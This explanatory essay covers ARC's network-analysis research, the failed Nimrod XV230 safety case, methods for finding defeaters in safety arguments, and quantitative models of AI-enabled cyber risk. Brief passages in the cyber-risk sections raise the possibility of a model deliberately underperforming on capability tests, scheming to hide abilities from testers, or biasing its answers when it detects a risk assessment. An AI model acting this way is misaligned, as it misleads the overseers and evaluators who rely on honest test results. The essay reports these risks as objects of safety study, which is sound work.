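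Their algorithm calculates how each layer changes the known distribution of the inputs, without running the network. It tracks averages, correlations between pairs of units and, with more computation, interactions among three or four. It ignores higher-order interactions, which is a more refined version of the presumption of independence. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and certain simple types of unit, the algorithm can reach a given high accuracy faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. They also found that it has to treat a unit's relation to itself separately, because that relation is much stronger than the unit's relations to other units. Without corrections for this, the error did not shrink as the networks got wider.

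In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they performed worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. The comparison also favors the algorithm because it counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in its present form the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling.

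The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded a high threshold, and gave their algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need. Taking that many samples is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. An extreme-value fit could also estimate the probability of events rarer than any in its sample, but it would have to assume a shape for the tail, whereas this algorithm approximates the tail from the network itself.

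Trained networks are much harder, because training creates the connections that the algorithm ignores. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes attempts on tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters (the numbers that training sets), the researchers worked out from the parameters alone that it makes about 1 error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understood a network with 32 parameters but failed with one with 432 parameters. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network, and large language models have billions of parameters or more.

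David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the programme can get past this. His main objection, quoted in a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that nobody knows how an explanation should divide its limited capacity among everything a network does. A reply in the same discussion argues that ARC's newer plan avoids the problem, because the estimator would need an explanation only for the structure that training has added and would handle whatever looks random without one. But the 2026 overview concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which someone has to find such structure and give it to an estimator.

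Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The results so far mainly address the easier half of the problem, because a random network has almost no structure to explain. But the second bet is unusually easy to check, because anyone can try to beat sampling on the network with 432 parameters.

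## The Nimrod safety case and the search for defeaters

People who write a safety case may not look hard for defeaters if they already believe that the system is safe. This happened with the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner.

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board.

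Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before the aircraft was lost, but he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

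### A hot duct beside the fuel

The Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another, so the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. It ran through the bottom of a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, close to fuel pipes, and could reach about 400 degrees. The manufacturer installed the duct in about 1969. The manufacturer's successor connected an extra air-conditioning system to the duct in about 1979 and fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

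Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling. It could escape through a relief valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. A leak from a fuel coupling, which joins two pipes, was the next most likely source. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that if the fuel did overflow, probably nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, so an analyst who looked only for failed parts would have missed the danger.

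From September 2002 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the MOD's own Nimrod project team carried out the third. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, dates the work from April 2001 to March 2005 and puts its cost at more than £400,000. The Military Aviation Authority lists several false statements in the result:

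| Statement in the safety case | The facts |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay. | The bay had neither detection nor suppression. |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while an engine starts. | Crews used it throughout the flight to supply the extra air-conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was poor in places and was missing from some parts. |
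| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006. |

If the last statement was meant as a rate for the whole aircraft, the fleet would have needed about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. Each fact in the table rebuts the statement beside it, and together the facts undercut any claim that a fire in the bay was improbable. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, could have corrected most of these errors. But according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), none of them took part, and very few knew that the safety case existed.

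### How an open hazard became tolerable

BAE's analysts listed the duct as a fire hazard, H73, but never assessed it properly. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately concealed the extent of these gaps from its customer. The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

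The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, later said that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action. In November 2004, before the team finished, a duct supplying the extra air-conditioning ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

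He traced much of the carelessness to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about this hazard. If the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without such a fire, the rule for failure-free tests would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 130,000 hours. Supporting a rate of one in a million hours would have required 3 million hours without such a fire. Conditions had also changed, because the aircraft were older and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

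The MOD team was also under pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that shrinking resources conflicted with growing demands on the fleet, but officials dismissed its concerns as crew-room comment. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

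BAE said in response to the review that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is reasonable about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. But it does not defend the safety case, whose claim about fire suppression was false whatever started the fire. Haddon-Cave's claim that a better safety case would have prevented the loss is harder to establish, because the MOD would also have had to act on it.

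### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority and changes to training, procurement and the care of old aircraft. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The cases would also be short and easy to understand. The full Nimrod case had been accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

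He also proposed changing the MOD's definition of a safety case from a compelling argument that a system "is safe" to one that provides "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The Military Aviation Authority reprints his criticisms, but its manual still uses the name "safety case" and essentially the old definition. Its auditors found that safety cases were too often stores of evidence with no clear argument connecting it to the claims. The nuclear regulator ONR includes the Nimrod case's shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

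Renaming the document would probably have made less difference than involving the maintainers, because an author who assumes that an aircraft is safe can just as easily assume that its risks are under control.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and to interpret new information in its favour. Haddon-Cave called many safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors argued that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is.

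Safety engineers disagree about how far the safety case format is to blame. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing list discussion among safety engineers, one participant said there was a real scientific disagreement about whether an explicit argument increases confirmation bias and makes a good review harder. He held that every kind of safety assurance needs strong review, and he understood Leveson to think that detailed rules reduce the effort such a review requires.

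The Nimrod case gives some support to both sides. The safety case gave false reassurance, but its written claims were specific enough that a mechanic could refute them by looking inside the bay. A vague assurance that the aircraft had always been safe would have been much harder to check. However, nobody involved had enough reason to criticise the claims.

### Eliminative argumentation

One remedy is to make the search for defeaters part of the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out a way to do this in *Eliminative Induction*, drawing on the philosophers Francis Bacon and L. Jonathan Cohen. In their method, later called eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and try to remove them one by one. Their confidence grows as they remove doubts, so a successful test counts only once someone has explained which doubt it removes.

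Engineers ask whether anything contradicts the claim, whether the evidence is valid, and whether the claim might not follow even from valid evidence. Pollock's term "undercutting defeater" covers the last two doubts, but Goodenough and colleagues call the second one "undermining".

Their example is the keypad of a medical device, which is supposed to have unambiguous markings. An expert review found no ambiguities, and logs showed no user errors. This leaves six specific doubts:

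- The experts reviewed an old version of the design.
- Their review process was deficient.
- The logs were inaccurate.
- There were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials were not typical.
- The conditions of use were not typical.

In the example, the engineers remove the first four doubts, so their confidence is "4 out of 6". Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6 and warn that it is not a fraction or a probability. The engineers can see from the two remaining doubts that they should next test the keypad with typical users in typical conditions.

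The score is a poor guide because it counts every doubt equally. Suppose a claim faces ten doubts, nine with a 1 in 1,000 chance each of making it false and one with a 1 in 10 chance. An engineer who removes the nine small doubts scores 9 out of 10 but leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false. An engineer who removes only the large doubt scores 1 out of 10 but leaves a chance of less than 1%.

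An author can also raise the score by dividing a removed doubt into parts. If the keypad team split one of its four removed doubts into five, the score would rise from 4 out of 6 to 8 out of 10 without any new evidence. If the team instead discovered and reported a new doubt, its score would fall, even though it understood the keypad better.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that the total is not very interesting and that reviewers should concentrate on the doubts that remain. This answers the objection to the score, but reviewers still have to judge how serious each remaining doubt is and check the doubts that others claim to have removed. H73 was on BAE's list, but it no longer looked like an open question once the MOD team had rated it "Tolerable".

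### Assurance 2.0 and the indefeasibility criterion

Someone can always think of another doubt, so engineers need to know when to stop looking. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use the indefeasibility criterion to decide this in the Assurance 2.0 method. A safety case meets the criterion when engineers have answered all reasonable objections so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision to use the system.

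*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording the search for defeaters as part of the case. A reviewer who disagrees with a step attaches a defeater to it, and the team investigates this doubt in a separate branch of the argument. If the team refutes the defeater, the branch stays in the record so that later reviewers need not repeat the work. If the defeater proves correct, the team must change the system or the argument, or accept a residual doubt. The team can also write a countercase, which argues that the top-level claim is false.

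*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates residual doubt with a system designed to tolerate two faults. The designers may have good evidence that tolerating two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault remains possible. They can accept that risk if they consider how likely a third fault is and what it would do, and then record their decision.

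Assurance 2.0 also requires reasoning steps to be deductive whenever possible, as Rushby proposed in 2015. Suppose the Nimrod's analysts had argued that the aircraft was safe because they had controlled every hazard on their list. This step would not have been deductive, because the list might have been incomplete. To make it deductive, they would have had to add a side-claim that the list covered all hazards and their combinations. That side-claim would have needed its own evidence, and the path from the relief valve to the hot duct would have defeated it.

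The requirement moves the doubt to the side-claim without removing it. In eliminative argumentation, an engineer would express the same doubt as the defeater "unless the list is incomplete", so the two methods are more similar than they appear. The advantage of the side-claim is that the authors must defend it even if no reviewer raises the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much a piece of evidence should increase belief in a claim. Suppose an assessor gives a pump an even chance of being sound, and a test passes 99% of sound pumps but also 90% of defective ones. After a pass, the assessor should be only 52% confident that the pump is sound. If the test passed only 5% of defective pumps, a pass would justify 95% confidence. Considering how often a defective pump would pass helps counter confirmation bias, because the assessor has to imagine that the claim is false.

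The software that supports Assurance 2.0 assumes that reviewers agree with a step unless they attach a defeater, so a step that nobody has read looks the same as one that everybody accepts. A reviewer as careless as QinetiQ's would leave a case with no visible objections. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish by writing down how they understand the system, its problems and their decision, which would be harder to do without reading the case.

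### Whether real systems can meet the standard

One objection to the indefeasibility criterion is that most real systems cannot meet it. Nobody can know what later information will reveal, and a complex aircraft has more possible interactions than any team can examine. Engineers who took the criterion literally might never approve anything, or might add evidence endlessly to protect themselves.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the assessment is "very demanding", because the world is uncertain and people understand it imperfectly. But they say the criterion concerns only credible doubts, some of which the team may accept as residual risks. For less critical systems, they allow engineers to accept less confidence in return for less effort, and to supplement the logical assessment with numerical estimates. They also want to avoid excessive caution, which can bloat safety cases and even lead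 to the rejection of good systems.

This makes the standard attainable but less objective than its name suggests, because it depends heavily on who decides which doubts are credible. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" might sincerely have said that no credible doubt remained. The standard works better as an instruction to keep looking for defeaters than as a pass-or-fail test, and it needs a judge who would lose nothing by finding one.

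### Evidence from practice

Published accounts show that engineers can use these methods on real systems, but not yet that the methods make those systems safer. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the software company's engineers to argue that their own product is unsafe, so that their confirmation bias helps them find faults. The company reports that this completely changed its safety cases, though it was judging its own work. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

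In 2023 Laure Millet, Simon Diemert and colleagues published an eliminative argument for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each of the collider's beams can store enough energy to melt about half a tonne of copper, so the system must divert the beam safely when something goes wrong. The collider had been running for more than a decade by then, so their work shows that the method can handle a complicated machine but not that it leads to a better design.

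Finding defeaters still depends heavily on the people involved. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that practitioners often struggle to find them systematically, partly because many assumptions in safety cases are implicit. Defeaters are also poorly documented. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Its proposed card records what the doubt is, who raised it and when, which part of the system it affects, why it matters and how the team dealt with it.

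The card also has space to list events that should prompt a reassessment. A card for H73 could have listed any rupture of a hot-air duct, and the MOD team would then have had to reconsider the hazard in November 2004. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested whether engineers who use them find more faults or make better decisions.

Researchers have also asked language models to generate defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this on two systems, and the models found defeaters that experts had already identified as well as plausible new ones. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested that model with the notation of eliminative argumentation and found that it could produce several types of defeater. Current models are far more capable, so these trials probably understate what engineers could now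 obtain.

A model given the Nimrod's maintenance records might well have flagged the claimed leak rate as doubtful. But a long list of machine-generated doubts could encourage the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave condemned if a busy team dismissed most of them unread. BAE's analysts had already listed the fatal hazard, but the MOD team still needed someone to investigate it.

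## Numerical estimates of cyber risk from AI

Researchers have tried in two ways to quantify the risk of releasing a language model that can help criminals break into computers. One group estimated the expected damage in dollars a year, which a company cannot get from even a careful list of doubts. Another group estimated how confident anyone could be in an argument that the risk is acceptable. Steve Barrett worked on both projects.

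AI companies usually manage such risks with capability thresholds. If a model scores above a set level on a test of hacking skill, the company adds safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a test score measures capability and not harm, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduce the harm enough. They propose to estimate the harm from each type of attack directly:

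expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(attempt succeeds) × damage per success

They estimate each factor twice, once for attackers without useful AI and once for attackers who have it, and call the increase uplift. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

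### A ransomware gang and its victims

In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million in resources uses ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The group looks for businesses with 75 to 250 employees that have not fixed a known flaw in internet-facing software. It copies the data before encrypting it so that it can also threaten to publish it, and hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

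Nobody counts such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number by starting with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about 9 groups, which they rounded to 10. Lower and higher assumptions gave 1 and 40, which they used as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

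Murray and colleagues' estimate that 40% of attackers both steal and encrypt data is especially doubtful. They chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Several other reports they consulted found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those attackers may not have encrypted anything. Using 83% would have doubled the estimated number of groups to about 19. Murray and colleagues published each step of their reasoning, so anyone with better data can replace the 40% and recalculate.

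They settled on 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. An estimate based on what such a group could manage had given 150, and one based on past attacks had given 350.

To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiplied the probabilities along the sequence. Rasmussen's team did the same with event trees, but here an attacker is trying to complete the sequence.

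The table shows how uplift accumulates. The numbers of groups and attempts without AI come from the study, and the other figures are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 240 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 36% |
| Chance of spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of stealing and encrypting the data | 60% | 72% |
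| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $36 million | $90 million |

Five factors each rise by 20%, and together these increases multiply the loss by about 2.5. A company that examined each factor separately might not find any of the increases alarming.

### From test scores to probabilities

No one has measured how much a given language model raises these probabilities in real attacks, so Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and chose five from across the range. They ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench had no such times, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four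 ways and combined the rankings.

They then asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest one a model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely criminals with full use of that model would be to succeed at a given step. The answers for the five tasks give a rough curve from test score to probability. Analysts can then use a new model's score to read a probability off the curve without interviewing the experts again.

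The link between the score and the probability is still a judgement. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although one scenario depends on fraudulent emails. The curve also ends at the hardest task, so it cannot distinguish a model that barely solves that task from a much stronger one.

A fault in the tests would affect many estimates at once. If testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperformed, nearly every probability derived from its scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this shared source of error to matter more than any other parameter, but they have not yet included it in their calculations.

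### Human and simulated experts

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers used a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert made private estimates, discussed them with the others in an online workshop, and then made a final set. For every quantity, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay between them. With five tasks for each of its ten factors, the ransomware scenario could require 50 such sets of answers.

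Some experts were less careful than others. One estimated a factor at a third of its assumed value without AI. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, however hard they were. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Reviewers might also have accepted doubtful figures without much thought. To check, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

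Human estimates took weeks or months to collect, so the researchers obtained them only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the calculation, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher.

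The simulated experts also agreed more closely, but this is only weak evidence that they were right, because all five answers came from the same model. Sometimes they predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too. This is a mistake, because an attacker can ignore any ability that doesn't help.

### What the simulations produced

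The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities feeding into it. The benchmark scores feed into the factors, and the factors feed into the yearly loss. As in the Reactor Safety Study, a computer produces a range from many random draws, but here each draw takes all its values from a single expert.

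Taking all the estimates in each calculation from one expert keeps consistently high or low estimates together. Suppose one expert puts two factors at 1 each and another puts them both at 10. Their products are 1 and 100, with an average of 50.5. Mixing the two experts' estimates freely would lower the average to about 30.

The resulting range covers epistemic uncertainty about the average yearly loss, but not variation from year to year, so losses in a year with a rare but enormous attack could fall well outside it. The method also gives every expert equal weight, so a few high estimates can dominate the mean, as Expert 5's did in the Livermore earthquake study. In the human estimates for ransomware, the mean lay above the middle half of the simulated values.

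Murray and colleagues calculated the risk at two levels of AI capability. The lower level represented the best models of October 2025, which solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The higher level represented a model that could solve them all. At the lower level, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails. At the higher level, it was higher still. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

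The other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, showed a fall in risk when attackers used the models of 2025. Part of the explanation was that the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of it came from how the ranges affected the averages. The researchers fitted quantities with a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

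If the number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 49, the mean is 15. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated risk drops by a third.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the figures can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. The Lewis committee gave similar advice about the Reactor Safety Study. Comparisons are less reliable here than in that study, because a difference between two scenarios may reflect only how widely the simulated experts spread their answers.

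The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which overstates the risk wherever a company's safeguards work. It leaves out any improvement in defences, which overstates the risk further. But it also cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, and this omission lowers its estimates.

### The cyber inability template

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases, because safety cases do not themselves try to map every route to harm. Someone still has to judge how far to trust the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to express that trust as a number.

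They started from a template that the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published in 2024. It sets out an inability argument, an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The top-level claim is that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The supporting claims are that the system would not make conventional attackers more dangerous, even without safeguards, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

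Developers of leading models can no longer use the template, because they cannot argue that their models lack strong cyber capabilities. GPT-4o, the best-known model in May 2024, solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, but some of the leading models of 2026 broke into real companies' systems during tests. The arithmetic that Barrett and colleagues applied to the template still works for any argument whose parts must all be true.

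### How small doubts accumulate

Testers cannot check in advance for a kind of attack nobody has seen, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues imagined a company claiming it could detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. They divided this into three claims: that the company detects the attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more days, and shuts the system down within another day.

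Each claim has some evidence and a side-claim explaining why the evidence is relevant. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful rehearsal, and the side-claim is that the rehearsal resembles a real emergency. A seventh component states that the three steps follow one another without delay. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned these probabilities to the first six:

| Step | Claim is true, given the evidence | Side-claim is true |
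|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shut the system down within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

They combined the components by two methods from Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies the probabilities:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The six figures in the table multiply to about 0.22, and with the seventh component the result is about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1:

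confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The six doubts already add up to 1.3, so this method guarantees no confidence at all.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how probable each component would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven are equally probable and independent, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 0.9927. The sum-of-doubts method requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is about 0.9929. With 100 components, each would need a probability of about 0.9995. Few people could honestly claim such confidence that a company would shut down a profitable product on time.

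The product method requires the components to be independent. The sum-of-doubts bound holds however they are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that it also requires independence. Suppose an argument has two components, each with a 90% probability of being true. The probability that both are true is 81% if they are independent, 80% if they are never false together, which is the sum-of-doubts bound, and 90% if a single cause would make both false.

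A shared cause therefore makes this kind of argument more likely to succeed than the product suggests, because every component must be true. It made the pair of reactor pumps less reliable because cooling needs only one pump to work. If the company offered two separate arguments for the same claim, a shared cause would make the pair less reliable, as it did with the pumps.

Both methods also penalise authors for disclosing hidden assumptions, as the score in eliminative argumentation does, because adding an assumption as a component lowers the calculated confidence. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to reward a more careful argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that this adjustment makes the result more subjective.

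A developer could replace the claim of acceptable risk with a more specific one instead of adjusting the result. For example, it could claim that the chance of losses above $1 billion in a year is no more than 1%. A risk model could then support that figure, and the developer might be able to defend the claim with more confidence.

### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of 50 simulated experts to estimate the probabilities for the components. All ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The experts gave their estimates, saw a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Experts whose answers changed least between rounds received the most weight.

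To test the panel, the researchers gave it 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, so its advantage might partly reflect caution. Its performance on questions about news events may also be a poor guide to how well it can judge the parts of a safety case.

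Barrett and colleagues next asked the panel about eight defeaters listed in the template. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being correct, including the objection that companies have too little incentive to shut a system down. It gave only a 19% chance to the eighth, the objection that a model might scheme to hide its abilities from testers who fine-tune it. If the eight were independent, the chance that none was correct would be about 1 in 3,700. The template was an unfinished example, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove most of the defeaters.

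The panel's answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points when the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but a model can also reliably give the same wrong answer. Giving more weight to experts who seldom change their answers could make such errors worse.

### Objections to confidence figures

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA had already challenged this kind of calculation in 2017. They reviewed the published techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their techniques with a worked example that gave a sensible result, not with experiments or historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system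 into service.

Many practitioners seem to share this suspicion. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that a single number could capture the quality of a piece of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the criticism should not apply to Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and because the calculation is conservative. This addresses counterexamples that depend on faulty logic or excessive optimism, but the confidence figures remain unvalidated, since nobody has shown that arguments rated at 95% are right 95% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute figures and recommend using them only for comparisons.

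In the seven-day example, suppose the company has time to investigate only one of two defeaters: that attackers often go undetected for longer than a day, or that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. In the researchers' illustration, refuting the first would raise the probability of detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and refuting the second would raise the probability of shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9. Overall confidence would rise by 42% in the first case and 12.5% in the second. The company should therefore start with detection, unless investigating it would take much more effort. This advice depends on the four probabilities being roughly right, but not on the values of the other components.

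### Checking the estimates against events

By September 2026, researchers still had no good way to check numerical estimates of AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the paper, also led both studies of yearly losses.

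Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that researchers most want to estimate have not happened, and few near misses are well documented. Earlier work had shown that simulated experts give coherent estimates that change in plausible directions, but not that the estimates are accurate. Human experts' estimates are not a firm standard for comparison because different groups of experts disagree. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity when language models estimate the dangers of language models. A more capable model might detect that it was part of a risk assessment and bias its answers.

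The independence assumptions are largely untested as well. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so these factors are likely to rise together. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten factors has 45. Estimating every relationship would require many more judgements, which might add as much uncertainty as they removed.

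Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the yearly loss but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and a company could act on that agreement. That agreement would not be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the total risk is below a limit. Scenarios that cover only some of the possible attacks tend to give a lower bound on the total, which cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

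Some parts of the estimates can be tested now. In a controlled trial, researchers can give one group of novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from another and compare how many complete each step. One of the ransomware models also implies that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

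If they do not notice it, that will be a rebutting defeater for the model, though other changes could hide the effect. For example, after a police operation against LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, the average ransom collected by its affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. As more criminals use AI, attacks carried out without it will become harder to find, so the baseline for measuring uplift may eventually have to come from trials alone.

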